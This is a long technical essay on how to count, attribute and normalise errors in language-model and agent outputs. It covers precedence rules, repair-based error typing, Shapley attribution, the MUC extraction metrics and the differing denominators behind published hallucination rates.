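| τ-bench | Retail customer service | 39 | 52 | 1.3 |
| Flash | Diagnosing faults in cloud services | 42 | 55 | 1.3 |
| Magentic-One | Open-ended web and file tasks | 44 | 295 | 6.7 |

Keeping one failure per run leaves out about a quarter of the failures in the first two systems and 85% of those in Magentic-One. Some of the omitted failures are consequences of the critical one, but others are separate mistakes that the agent corrected.

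*AgentRx* selects an error only if the agent didn't recover from it, which can change the label a run gets. In one run, the agent in charge got past an early failure by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. It later made up details of a file and never recovered. A rule that keeps the first error, like ErrorMap's, could select the early failure, while *AgentRx* selects the later one.

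Choosing the last visible error can be just as misleading. In another run, an agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around the file. Much later, a safety filter blocked a request. The annotators labelled the run as invented information, but the automated version of *AgentRx* attributed the failure to the filter. If this mistake were repeated across many runs, safety filters would seem a much more common cause of failure than they are.

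Other researchers define the root cause by what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting that step would have made the run succeed. Several steps in one run can meet this test, and the method picks the earliest by convention. *DeFA* (2026) uses a similar test but picks the step that explains the failure most directly.

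These rules can give different counts for the same runs. In an example from *DeFA*, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. *DeFA* attributes the failure to step 16. If correcting step 12 would also have made the run succeed, the earliest-step rule would select step 12 instead, and the failure would count as a retrieval error rather than a reasoning error.

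Experts don't always agree on which steps caused a failure either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined the steps of 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

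For this reason, In and colleagues keep every step that any expert marked and rank the steps by how many experts chose them. This avoids forcing one answer, but it means the totals count suspected causes, and one run can contribute several.

### Recording more than one error

The simplest remedy is multi-label coding, which gives each output every error label that applies. The order of the tests then no longer affects the counts, and an evaluator can see which types occur together. But this doesn't fix masking, because a test that never ran can't produce a label. It also counts consequences alongside causes, so Bielik-Minitron-7B's misplaced tool names would still be counted under two types.

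Asking for evidence of every type may also encourage a labeller to find some. Beesetty lists this as one of several possible reasons the inspector recorded Collapse so often.

A second option is to choose a primary label and add others only under strict conditions. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model label 30 failed runs from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated everyday apps. The seven labels included failing to look up necessary information, overlooking information already on the screen, and misunderstanding the task. For the primary label, the model had to choose the error to repair "if you could only fix one root cause".

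The model could add a second or third label only if that error contributed separately to the failure and wasn't just a symptom, or if the task would still have failed with one error removed. It also had to support each label with evidence from the run.

This rule would give Bielik-Minitron-7B's misplaced tool name one label, because the tool error follows from it. A fenced output whose text is too long would get two labels, because it would still fail without the fence. The rule is hard to apply because the labeller has to judge what would have happened without the first error, and the experts in the study by In and colleagues often disagreed about this.

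The extra labels are useful only if the evaluator reports them. Jiang and colleagues chart only the primary label for each run, so their chart doesn't show how often two causes occurred together. They count 11 runs in which the agent lacked information, 10 in which it overlooked information, and 9 others.

### Removing a fault and testing again

The best remedy for masking is to remove the outer fault and test what remains, as Verma did with fences. This needs no new model outputs, and it finds actual errors instead of estimating their number. The evaluator can repeat the process, first making the text readable, then checking individual fields, then checking the relations between them.

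Removing a fault to find the errors it hides works only when the repair doesn't require a guess. A program can safely delete a code fence or a stray comma, but it can't restore a record that breaks off halfway. The evaluator should count the missing part of that record as unknown rather than assume that the model left those fields out.

Retesting stored outputs also doesn't show exactly how a live system would behave. If Verma had accepted fenced outputs whose contents were valid, the failure rate among the stored attempts would have fallen from 28.2% to 20.0%. But a live system would then have made fewer retries, so the set of attempts would have been different. The problem is greater for agents, because correcting an early step can change everything that follows. An evaluator would need to run the agent again from that step or judge what it would have done.

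Changing the order of the tests is a useful check on a precedence rule, and Beesetty notes that it takes only one more pass over the stored results. This requires a program that records the result of every test rather than stopping at the first match. The check doesn't identify a correct order, so if reordering changes the result, the evaluator should report the overlapping counts instead.

### When one label is enough

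A single label makes sense when someone has to make a single choice, such as which team at a company should receive a failed output, or where a developer should start reading a record of 100 steps. The critical failure in *AgentRx* suits these choices, provided nobody treats the totals as a count of everything that went wrong.

A single label can also work when the tests follow stages that must happen in order. Jiang and colleagues classified 30 failures in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, by the first stage the agent didn't complete. A script checked whether the agent had seen the right object, picked it up, cleaned, heated or cooled it if necessary, and put it in the right place. An agent that never saw the object couldn't have completed any later stage, so the single label loses little information. The method is less reliable for tasks with two objects. If the agent found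 only one, the script records the failure to find the other and misses any mistake the agent made with the one it found.

A single label per failure is also enough to identify the most common error type if the overlap is small enough. Type A gets the most labels, whatever the order of the tests, if the failures that match only A outnumber all the failures that match B, for each other type B. This holds even in the worst case for A, when A is tested last and B first.

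Claude Sonnet 5's failures in Beesetty's data pass this test. Collapse was the only match for 51.6% of them, so no other category could have matched more than 48.4%. The failures of all twelve models together don't pass, because 26.4% matched only Collapse while 64.7% matched Drift.

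## Can errors be classified by the change that would repair them?

People often disagree about what kind of mistake an output contains. An evaluator who has a reference output can avoid some of these judgements by finding the edits that would turn the output into the reference and classifying each error by its edit. For example, an error is a missing field if the edit inserts a page count, and an extra field if the edit deletes the publisher. A program can do this, and two evaluators who apply the same rules to the same outputs will get the same counts.

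### From edits to error types

*Error-Driven Analysis of Challenges in Coreference Resolution* (Kummerfeld and Klein, 2013) uses repairs to classify the errors of systems that work out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Such a system might put "President Clinton", "he" and "I" in one group. A program corrects the system's groups in five stages: it adjusts the boundaries of expressions, splits groups that mix different people or things, removes extra expressions, adds missing ones and merges groups that belong together. It then sorts these edits into seven error types. For example, a merge on its own means that the system divided the expressions for one person or thing into two groups. Two of the systems had almost the same scores, but one made more than twice as many "extra mention" errors as the other.

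Das, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Error Analysis for Document-level Information Extraction*, adapted the method to records. A news report may describe several attacks, and a system should produce one record for each, with fields such as victim and weapon. The program works in three steps:

1. It matches the system's records to the reference records. It tries every possible pairing, including those that leave some records unmatched, and keeps the one with the highest F1 over all the values. If several pairings tie, it keeps the one with the fewest errors.
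2. It edits the system's records until they equal the reference records.
3. It translates the edits into error types.

| Edit | Error type |
|---|---|
| Change where a value begins or ends | Span error |
| Move a value to another field of the same record | Incorrect role |
| Remove a second mention of the same person or thing | Duplicate value |
| Remove a value that belongs in another record | Wrong record |
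| Remove a value that belongs in no record | Spurious value |
| Add a value | Missing value |
| Remove a whole record | Spurious record |
| Add a whole record | Missing record |

Five further types combine these edits, as when a value is in the wrong field and also cut short, for a total of 13.

The matching step can be slow, because five predicted and five reference records can be paired in 1,546 ways. It also affects the counts, because a system that produces many records has more chances of a match and so may seem to miss fewer. Das and colleagues suggest this is one reason DyGIE++, which tended to produce too much, missed about as many records as another system, GTT, on two of their three datasets.

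An invented record with five values could count as one error or as six. The program counts it as one spurious record and totals its values separately, so long invented records can't inflate the ordinary count of spurious values. That count covers only values added to records that have a match in the reference. The program treats the values of missing records the same way.

Das and colleagues compared two neural systems, DyGIE++ and GTT, with four systems from a 1992 evaluation. Both neural systems are now well behind the state of the art. The test used reports of terrorist incidents in Latin America. Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct, and recall is the share of reference values the system found.

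| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE NLToolset (best of 1992) | 56.7% | 52.1% | 54.3% |
| GTT | 63.2% | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| DyGIE++ | 61.9% | 36.3% | 45.8% |

The 1992 systems missed fewer records and values than the neural ones, but they invented more of them and made more span errors. Of the neural systems, GTT missed 86 records and DyGIE++ missed 97. Missing information was the main problem for every system, which suggested that developers should make the neural ones less cautious. *MultiMUC* (2024) later ran the same program on GTT's output in several languages, and missing values again made up most of the errors.

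### When two repairs are equally cheap

Suppose the book schema has an optional translator field, and a model leaves the author field empty and lists Ana Reyes as the translator. A program could repair this by moving her name to the author field, or by deleting it from the translator field and inserting it in the author field. If a deletion and an insertion each have a weight of 1, the error type depends on the weight given to a move.

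| Cost of a move | Cheapest repair | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move | One misplaced value |
| 2 | Either | Depends on how the program breaks ties |
| 3 | Delete and insert | One hallucinated value and one missing field |

Published programs permit different edits. Kummerfeld and Klein's program has no edit that moves an expression from one group to another, so a pronoun in the wrong group needs a split and a merge, and often counts as two errors. Das and colleagues' program allows moves between fields, and makes these and the boundary changes before any other edit. Both choices are reasonable, but the counts depend on them, so evaluators need to publish the permitted edits and their weights or order.

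### What a repair is worth

Counting edits gives every error equal weight. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) instead weights each error type by how much the score would rise without it. The paper covers object detection, in which a system marks the objects in a picture, names them and assigns each a confidence level. The six error types are a wrong name, a poor position, both together, a duplicate, background mistaken for an object, and a missed object. A program corrects all errors of one type, recalculates the score (which runs from 0 to 100), and returns to the original output before correcting the next type.

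The weights can reveal changes that barely show in the overall score. When developers added a component to Mask R-CNN to favour well-placed outlines, the model's score rose only from 58.1 to 58.3. The weight of position errors fell from 9.3 points to 7.8, as intended, but the weights of wrong names, background errors and missed objects all rose slightly.

The gains from separate corrections don't add up to the total shortfall. The original Mask R-CNN scores 58.1. Removing all false detections would add 15.9 points, and discounting all missed objects would add 17.8. Adding both gains to the score gives 91.8, but making both corrections together would raise it to 100, so 8.2 points appear only when the corrections are combined.

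An older tool kept each correction in place while it tested the next. Its gains add up to the total improvement, but they exaggerate the importance of whichever error types it corrects last. When Bolya and colleagues corrected background errors earlier in the order, the same errors seemed much less important. They prefer to measure each type from the original output because developers never work on a system from which another type has completely vanished.

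A correct repair can lower a score if it is made before other errors are repaired. Kummerfeld and Klein found that merging divided groups reduced precision on one measure by an average of 10 points across ten systems, because some of the merged groups still contained expressions that referred to something else.

A large gain from correcting one type of error doesn't show which part of the system caused those errors. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) examined the components of object detectors and found that the errors *TIDE* classifies as poor positions came mostly from the component that names objects, so a developer who relied on the error type would have worked on the wrong component.

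### Averaging over the order of repairs

Suppose a book record has a wrong year, a missing page count and a stray comma that stops a program from reading it. The score is the percentage of the record's four fields that are right, or 0 if the program can't read it. The gain from each repair depends on which repairs came before it.

| Order of repairs | Gain from comma | Gain from year | Gain from pages |
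|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, year, pages | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Comma, pages, year | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Year, comma, pages | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Pages, comma, year | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Year, pages, comma | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pages, year, comma | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **75** | **12.5** | **12.5** |

Unlike changing the order of classification tests, this leaves every label the same and changes only the gains.

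The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share a joint profit fairly. For *N* repairs, the value of repair *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*N*!) Σ [*v*(*B* plus *i*) − *v*(*B*)].

The sum runs over all *N*! orders, *B* is the set of repairs that come before *i* in a given order, and *v* is the score after a set of repairs is made. The values always add up to the total gain, which is 100 here.

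The Shapley values divide the whole shortfall among its sources, while the single gains in *TIDE* measure the effect of fixing one source alone. A developer who plans to fix only the comma should therefore expect the single gain of 50, not the Shapley value of 75.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Many orders pass through the same sets of repairs, so a program needs only 2^*N* scores rather than *N*!, but that is still 1,024 for 10 repairs and over a million for 20. Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe (2024) used Shapley values to divide a corrected sentence's score among its individual edits in *Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction*. They considered the exact calculation impractical for sentences with more than 11 edits, about 3% of their data.

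For longer sentences, they averaged over 64 random orders, which took a second or less per sentence. The approximation worked well enough for two of their three scoring methods. For the third, the average error was 0.066, larger than the average size of the values (0.052). An evaluator can reduce the computation by repairing all errors of a type together, as *TIDE* does, since six types need only 64 scores.

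Shapley values also reproduce any flaws in the score. One scoring method penalized changing "u" to "you", so this correct edit received a large negative value.

*What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (Xu, Li and Ma, 2026) provides a real example of order dependence. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 were each given 16 images and asked to find two characters, then use a codebook in one of the images to turn the characters' colours and head shapes into code names. The researchers repaired the models' input rather than their output. They added a transcript of the codebook, a description of the two characters, or both, and asked for a new answer. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

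| Information added | Gain when added first | Gain when added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | −6.0 | +2.8 | −1.6 |
| Characters | +54.6 | +63.4 | +59.0 |

The models' main difficulty was identifying the characters, whatever the order. Formatting mostly explains why the codebook seems to help or hurt depending on when it is added. When Xu and colleagues ignored the required answer format, the codebook's gains were +0.5 and +1.9.

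### Repairing an agent's run

An agent's run usually has no reference to edit towards, because many sequences of steps could succeed. An evaluator can instead change one step, let the agent continue, and see whether it completes the task. But agents behave differently from run to run, so the agent may succeed by chance rather than because of the change. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed in at least one repeat.

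One study collected 536 failures from 600 runs of three agent systems on web tasks. Each of its four failure categories has its own kind of repair instruction, and a failure can belong to more than one category. Annotators also chose one primary category for each failure.

| Category | What the repair asks for | Failures in category | Failures with it as primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a constraint of the task | An action that respects the constraint | 439 | 125 |
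| Repeats itself or stalls | An action that makes progress | 288 | 69 |
| Leaves a runtime problem unresolved | A solution before continuing | 289 | 203 |
| Plan, action and outcome disagree | A decision that reconciles them | 466 | 139 |

The categories overlap heavily, and each failure falls into 2.8 of them on average. Unresolved runtime problems are the most common primary category, but they rank third when all labels are counted, with one more failure than the lowest-ranked category.

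To test the repairs, software replayed each recorded run up to a suspicious step, added the instruction for the error category it had detected there, and let the agent continue.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |
| Restart without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart with the model's own criticism | 3 | 4.29% |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |

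This is good evidence that targeted repairs work better than repeated attempts. It is weaker evidence for the categories, because the method chose both the step and the instruction. Giving the wrong category's instruction at the same step would help separate their effects. The method also left about 80% of the failures unrepaired, so the experiment can't confirm what was wrong in those runs.

A repair can also lead to the accepted answer without removing the original fault. In one task, an agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. After a restart, the agent gave the accepted answer of 30%, but it still lacked the weather records and was relying on general historical patterns.

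The human labels also depend on judgement. Three annotators worked independently, agreeing on the primary category with a kappa of 0.62, and a fourth person then reviewed each case. The reviewer's final categories differed from the annotators' combined labels in 113 of the 536 cases (21%). The reviewer added 123 labels that no annotator had given and removed 69 that at least one had given.

The reviewer's influence on the primary categories may have been larger. Pairs of annotators agreed on the primary category about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Both figures can be right only if more than 80% of the annotators' choices fell in one category, but no category has more than 38% in the final data. Either the reviewer changed many of the primary categories or one of the published figures is wrong.

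The available repairs also limit which explanations an evaluator can test. *DoVer* (2025) checks explanations of agent failures by editing messages and rerunning the agents. It edits only the messages of the agent in charge, so it is poorly suited to failures caused by a missing tool.

### More than one right answer

Suppose the source describes two editions of *The Harbour Light*, one from 1987 with 312 pages and one from 1994 with 330, and the request doesn't specify which to record. The model answers 1987 and 330 pages. Changing the page count to 312 would make the answer match the first edition, and changing the year to 1994 would make it match the second. Either repair takes one edit, so choosing the closest correct answer doesn't settle whether the error is in the year or the page count. A reader would say the model had mixed up the two editions, but neither edit describes that mistake.

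The problem is worse for free text. Goto and colleagues note that references in grammar correction can't cover every valid correction. References can also be wrong or debatable. Bolya and colleagues attributed 30 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident position errors to bad annotations, along with 50 of 100 background errors. Some cases had no clear answer, such as whether a mannequin counts as a person.

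*MQM-APE* (2024) classifies translation errors without a reference. A language model repairs each suspected error separately, then compares the repaired translation with the original. The method keeps the error only if the repair improved the translation. This removes false alarms, but the model has to judge its own repairs. Because the method tests each repair alone, it can also discard a real error whose repair helps only after another repair, such as the wrong year in the unreadable book record.

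## What should each count be divided by?

The readable outputs among the ten book records contained two hallucinated values. The hallucination rate can be from 5% to 40%, depending on what an evaluator divides that count by.

| Divide by | Question | Hallucinated values |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | How many records contain this error? | 2/10 = 20% |
| Failed outputs | How many of the faulty records contain it? | 2/8 = 25% |
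| Labels | How much of everything that went wrong is of this type? | 2/14 = 14.3% |
| Fields | How much of the requested data has this error? | 2/40 = 5% |
| Values the model gave | How many of the values in the answers are invented? | 2/26 = 7.7% |
| Opportunities | How often does the model invent a value when the source gives none? | 2/5 = 40% |

The eight failed outputs are the six readable ones with errors and the two malformed ones. The 14 labels are 12 for field errors and one for each malformed output. The model gave 26 values in the readable outputs, 24 for fields that the source covers and two that it invented. Free text has no fields, so evaluators often divide by the number of words instead.

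An error rate "per output" can mean the share of outputs with at least one error or the average number of errors per output. The three missing fields were in two of the ten records, so 20% of the outputs had a missing field, but the average was 0.3 missing fields per output.

Percentages with different denominators often appear side by side. For example, Singh and colleagues divide parse failures by the number of records but value errors by the number of values. A higher percentage of value errors therefore doesn't by itself show that they affect more records than parse failures do.

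### Counting the opportunities

An opportunity is a place where an error of a given type could have occurred and the evaluator would have seen it. For example, a model can hallucinate a value only where the source doesn't give one, and the readable outputs had five such fields.

Dividing by opportunities helps when the data change. Suppose a second batch of ten records is fully readable, but the source gives no value for 20 of the 40 fields. If the model still invents a value for 40% of such fields, it will hallucinate eight values. The rate per field rises from 5% to 20%, although the model behaves as before.

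The number of opportunities for an error can depend on the model as well as the data. A value can be wrong only if the model gives one, so the three wrong values in the example had 24 opportunities (12.5%), not 27. A model that leaves every difficult field blank will have a low rate of wrong values, which will look good unless the reader also sees how many fields are missing.

The opportunities for some errors can't be counted. A model could add any number of fields that the schema doesn't contain, so an evaluator can only report how many outputs contain an extra field, or the number of extra fields per output. Other errors have so few opportunities that a single error changes the rate substantially. With only five silent fields, one more invented value would have raised the rate from 40% to 60%.

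### Three kinds of error, three denominators

Developers of extraction systems worked on this problem long before language models. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) were a series of evaluations in which systems filled in records from texts. For the fifth, Chinchor and Sundheim (1993), in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, describe a program that compares each value with a reference and puts it in one of six categories:

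- correct (COR)
- partial (PAR), a near match
- incorrect (INC), a wrong value
- missing (MIS), where only the reference has a value
- spurious (SPU), where only the system has a value
- noncommittal (NON), where both are blank

The main measure counts a partial match as half an error:

error per response fill = (INC + PAR/2 + MIS + SPU) / (COR + PAR + INC + MIS + SPU)

Three further measures separate the kinds of error:

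undergeneration = MIS / (COR + PAR + INC + MIS)

overgeneration = SPU / (COR + PAR + INC + SPU)

substitution = (INC + PAR/2) / (COR + PAR + INC)

The undergeneration count is divided by the number of values the system should have given, and the overgeneration count by the number it gave. The substitution count is divided by the number of places where both the system and the reference have a value.

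Chinchor and Sundheim use three invented systems to show why the separate measures matter. Each system has 10 correct values, 10 partial matches and 35 correctly blank fields.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Missing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Spurious | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Error per response fill** | **73%** | **73%** | **73%** |
| Undergeneration | 0% | 44% | 36% |
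| Overgeneration | 18% | 29% | 0% |
| Substitution | 67% | 40% | 57% |

All three have 40 errors out of 55, but A has no missed values and C has no invented ones, so a developer would work on different problems in each.

The table also shows that equal counts can give unequal rates. A and B each have 10 spurious values, but B gave only 35 values in total and A gave 55, so a larger proportion of B's are spurious. B and C each missed 20 values, but C had 55 to find and B had 45. (The number can differ because some values in a MUC reference are optional.)

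The same formulas work for the ten book records. If the text "1987" counts as a match for the number 1987, the readable outputs have 21 correct values, 3 incorrect, 3 missing and 2 spurious. The overall error is 8/29, or 27.6%. Undergeneration is 11.1% and substitution is 12.5%, the same as the rates per opportunity, but overgeneration is 7.7%, compared with 40% per opportunity. People who use the database need the 7.7%, because it is the share of the database's values that are invented. The 40% is the rate to use when deciding whether to run the model on sources with many gaps.

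Evaluators must also decide how to count whole records that are missing or invented. The official MUC-5 score counts every value inside them as an error, while an alternative score leaves those values out. In a sample report for one system, the error per response fill was 61% with these values and 36% without them.

Another choice is whether to pool the counts or average the rates. Suppose a model makes one error in 2 opportunities on one field and one error in 98 on another. The average of the two rates is 25.5%, but the pooled rate is 2%. *MUC-7 Test Scores*, a guide to the results of a later conference in the series, specifies pooling for the overall scores. Averaging is reasonable if every field matters equally, but it lets a rarely used field strongly affect the result.

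### Why MUC left out blank fields

The formulas omit fields that the system correctly left blank. Chinchor and Sundheim acknowledged that this may seem unreasonable to someone who wants to use the system, since these blanks are correct answers. They were concerned that a blank doesn't show whether the system recognised that there was nothing to report or failed to find anything.

To see the difficulty, suppose a form has 100 fields and the source gives values for only 20 of them. One system returns an empty form. Another finds 15 of the 20 values, gets the other 5 wrong and invents 20 more.

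| | Empty form | Working system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 25 |
| Error rate, correct blanks included | 20/100 = 20% | 25/100 = 25% |
| Error rate, correct blanks left out | 20/20 = 100% | 25/40 = 62.5% |

Giving credit for fields correctly left blank favors a system that fills in nothing. Chinchor and Sundheim found that this credit would have changed the rank of all 17 systems on one of the two test sets from MUC-4, the previous conference. The ranks of immature systems that left most fields empty would have changed the most.

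Modern models can also leave too many fields blank, so this is still a good reason to keep correct blanks out of an overall error rate. But evaluators should record correct blanks, because they are needed to count the opportunities for hallucination. In the book records, the model filled two of the five silent fields and correctly left the other three blank.

### The slot error rate

F1, the usual summary of precision and recall, also involves a choice about how to count errors. Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, rewrite it in terms of correct values (*C*), substitutions (*S*), deletions (*D*, missing values) and insertions (*I*, spurious values):

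1 − F1 = (*S* + (*D* + *I*)/2) / (*C* + *S* + (*D* + *I*)/2)

Missing and spurious values each count as half an error. Makhoul and colleagues see no reason for this discount and argue that it makes systems look better than they are.

They also object to the MUC-5 measure, because spurious values appear in its denominator as well as its numerator. Suppose one system returns nothing, and another misses every value and also invents some. Both have a MUC-5 error of 100%, although the second leaves its user with false values to remove. Makhoul and colleagues therefore divide by the number of values in the reference, which is the same for every system:

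slot error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / (*C* + *S* + *D*)

If the second system invents one value for every five in the reference, its slot error rate is 120%. This correctly ranks it below the system that returns nothing, although a rate above 100% looks odd.

The choice of measure visibly affects real results. The table gives the best system's error in each of three tests from MUC-6, with the ten book records for comparison.

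| Test | 1 − F1 | MUC-5 measure | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3.6% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Descriptions of people and organisations | 20.0% | 29.5% | 30.8% |
| Events | 43.6% | 56.5% | 61.2% |
| Book records (readable outputs) | 20.8% | 27.6% | 29.6% |

In the MUC-6 tests, the slot error rate is roughly one and a half times as large as 1 − F1.

The objection to F1 is weaker than it sounds. Doubling the top and bottom of the formula gives (2*S* + *D* + *I*) / (2*C* + 2*S* + *D* + *I*), in which a missing or spurious value counts once and a wrong value counts twice. This can be sensible, because a wrong value both omits the right answer and adds a false one. Chinchor and Sundheim call this a reasonable model in many cases, though not in others, such as partial matches. The main problem is that most readers don't know F1 weights errors this way.

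Dividing by the number of values in the reference also allows a rough forecast of how many errors a system will make on new documents. MUC-5 had a similar measure, called richness-normalised error. The system in the sample report made 10,662.5 errors, or 0.88 to 0.90 per value in the reference, depending on whether optional values count. On new documents with 2,000 values to extract, it should make about 1,800 errors. Chinchor and Sundheim weren't sure how well such forecasts would work. Spurious values probably make them less accurate, since a system can invent values even in a document with nothing to extract.

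### Outputs that nobody can read

The two malformed book records should have contained 7 of the 34 values in the source. There are three ways to treat them when calculating the rate of missing fields:

| Treatment | Rate |
|---|---|
| Leave the malformed outputs out entirely | 3/27 = 11.1% |
| Count no errors in them, but keep their values in the denominator | 3/34 = 8.8% |
| Count all their values as missing | 10/34 = 29.4% |

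The first rate describes the outputs that someone could check. It is a fair estimate for all ten only if the malformed outputs would have had a similar proportion of missing fields. That is doubtful if the model is more likely to break the format on long or difficult records.

The second treatment is easy to apply by accident, since a program that finds no missing fields in an unreadable output may record zero. This makes a model look better each time it produces an unreadable output. The 8.8% is useful only as a lower limit, which assumes that the malformed outputs contained all seven values.

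The third rate, 29.4%, is the upper limit. It is also the share of values that never reach the database if a company discards malformed outputs, since 10 of the 34 are then lost whatever the unreadable text contained. This does not mean that the model overlooks nearly a third of the facts in its sources.

In *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026) take the strictest approach, giving every invalid output the worst possible score. They asked models questions about collections of social media posts, such as how many posts were negative. For numerical answers, they divided each error by the number of posts and combined the results into an average error, where 0 is perfect.

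In collections where people had originally given each post one label, 85% to 89% of numerical answers were valid, compared with 91% to 94% where posts could have several labels. The worst-score rule added 0.074 to the average error for the first group and 0.057 for the second. That difference of 0.017 comes from formatting, not from how well the models count. It is about half of the 0.033 gap between the open-weight models' average errors on counting questions, which were 0.457 for the first group and 0.424 for the second. The paper acknowledges that formatting explains part of the gap, and readers can see this only because it reports the validity rates separately.

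Refusals raise the same issue. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models writing code refer to software packages that don't exist. One rate divides invented references by all package references. The other divides answers with at least one invented reference by all answers, including refusals and answers without usable code. Those two kinds of answer together made up 1.3% of the total for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31.5% for GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting.

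Refusals contain no package references, so they don't affect the rate per reference, but they lower the rate per answer. If a model refuses 30 of 100 requests and invents a package in 7 of the other 70, its rate is 7% of all answers but 10% of the answers that contain code. The 7% measures how often a request leads to an invented package, but it would be misleading as evidence of how accurately the model names packages when it writes code.

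### Why shares mislead

A rate divides an error count by the number of outputs or opportunities for error, while a share divides it by the number of errors or failed outputs. Of the eight failed book records, two are malformed, two have a missing field and two have a hallucinated value (25% each), while three have a data-type confusion and three have a wrong value (37.5% each). These shares add up to 150% because some records have more than one type of error. Dividing by the total number of labels instead gives shares that add up to 100%.

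Shares of either kind can change when nothing has happened to the error in question. Suppose a developer fixes most of a model's format errors:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Format errors per 1,000 outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Omissions per 1,000 outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Omissions as a share of these errors | 50% | 83% |

In a chart of shares, the model would now appear to leave out much more information, although it leaves out the same amount as before. Similarly, when Tenckhoff and colleagues enforced a schema on the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model they tested, the share of wrong values rose while the number of wrong values hardly changed.

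Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* by dividing each count by the total number of outputs. They asked nine open-weight models to turn sets of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Another model, Kimi K3, labelled the errors using six overlapping categories. The table covers inputs that the models themselves had classified as factual, and its last column converts the rates into shares.

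| Models | Wrong language or copied input | Hallucinated information | Sum of all six rates | Hallucination as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% | 8% |
| Large | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 18% |

The large models hallucinated in a sixth as many outputs as the small ones, but hallucination made up more than twice as large a share of their errors. A reader who saw only the shares could conclude that larger models hallucinate more. A second judging model found more hallucinations in both groups, but the rate was still lower for the large models (3.2%) than for the small ones (13.0%).

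Shares are still useful for dividing up work on a single model. A developer with one week for fixes needs to know which errors make up most of the current failures, and shares show this directly. Rates are safer for comparing two models, or one model before and after a change.

### One name, several hallucination rates

Published "hallucination rates" can have any of these denominators. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examines systems that retrieve legal texts and use them to answer questions. It reports four rates for the same set of answers. Two are the proportion of claims that are hallucinated and the proportion of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. The other two are strict versions of these, which count only claims that contradict the reference answer, not those that merely lack support.

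The rate per answer depends heavily on answer length. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being hallucinated, about 40% of answers with 10 claims and 64% of answers with 20 will contain at least one hallucination. Hallucinations in real answers may cluster, which would lower these figures. The legal study therefore also looks at whether a few answers contain most of the hallucinated claims.

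A single benchmark can use different units for different subjects. *HalluHard* (2026), which tests models in multi-turn conversations, checks each claim separately for most subjects. For programming, it marks a whole response as hallucinated if the response contains any of three kinds of hallucination, because a claim about a function may make sense only alongside the rest of the code. That reason is sound, but because the units differ, a higher rate for programming wouldn't by itself show that models hallucinate more when they write code.

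*MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of how well medical assistants remember a patient's history, uses the same name, hallucination rate, for the share of wrong answers in which the model didn't decline to answer. Suppose one model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and attempts an answer in 9 of those cases, while another gets 50 wrong and attempts an answer in 30. Their hallucination rates are 90% and 60%, although the first model misled its user less often. The rate shows how a model behaves when it fails, so readers also need the number of wrong answers to interpret it.

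### Errors per word

In free text, an evaluator can count the errors but often can't say how many places there were for an error to occur. Translators usually divide by the number of words. The most widely used system is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a reviewer marks each error in a translation and gives it a type and a severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the basic calculation:

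penalty total = Σ (number of errors × severity multiplier × type weight)

raw score = 100 × (1 − penalty total / number of words)

The sum covers every combination of type and severity. The standard multipliers are 0 for a neutral change, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Each type has a weight of 1 unless the evaluator chooses otherwise. A 1,000-word translation with ten minor errors and two major ones has 20 penalty points and a score of 98.

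The word count usually comes from the source text, so that a wordy translation doesn't get a better score for the same errors. Some evaluators count the words of the translation instead. For example, *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports penalty points per 100 words of the official translation. It also reports a pooled version that divides the total points by the total words, so that a page with few words can't dominate the average.

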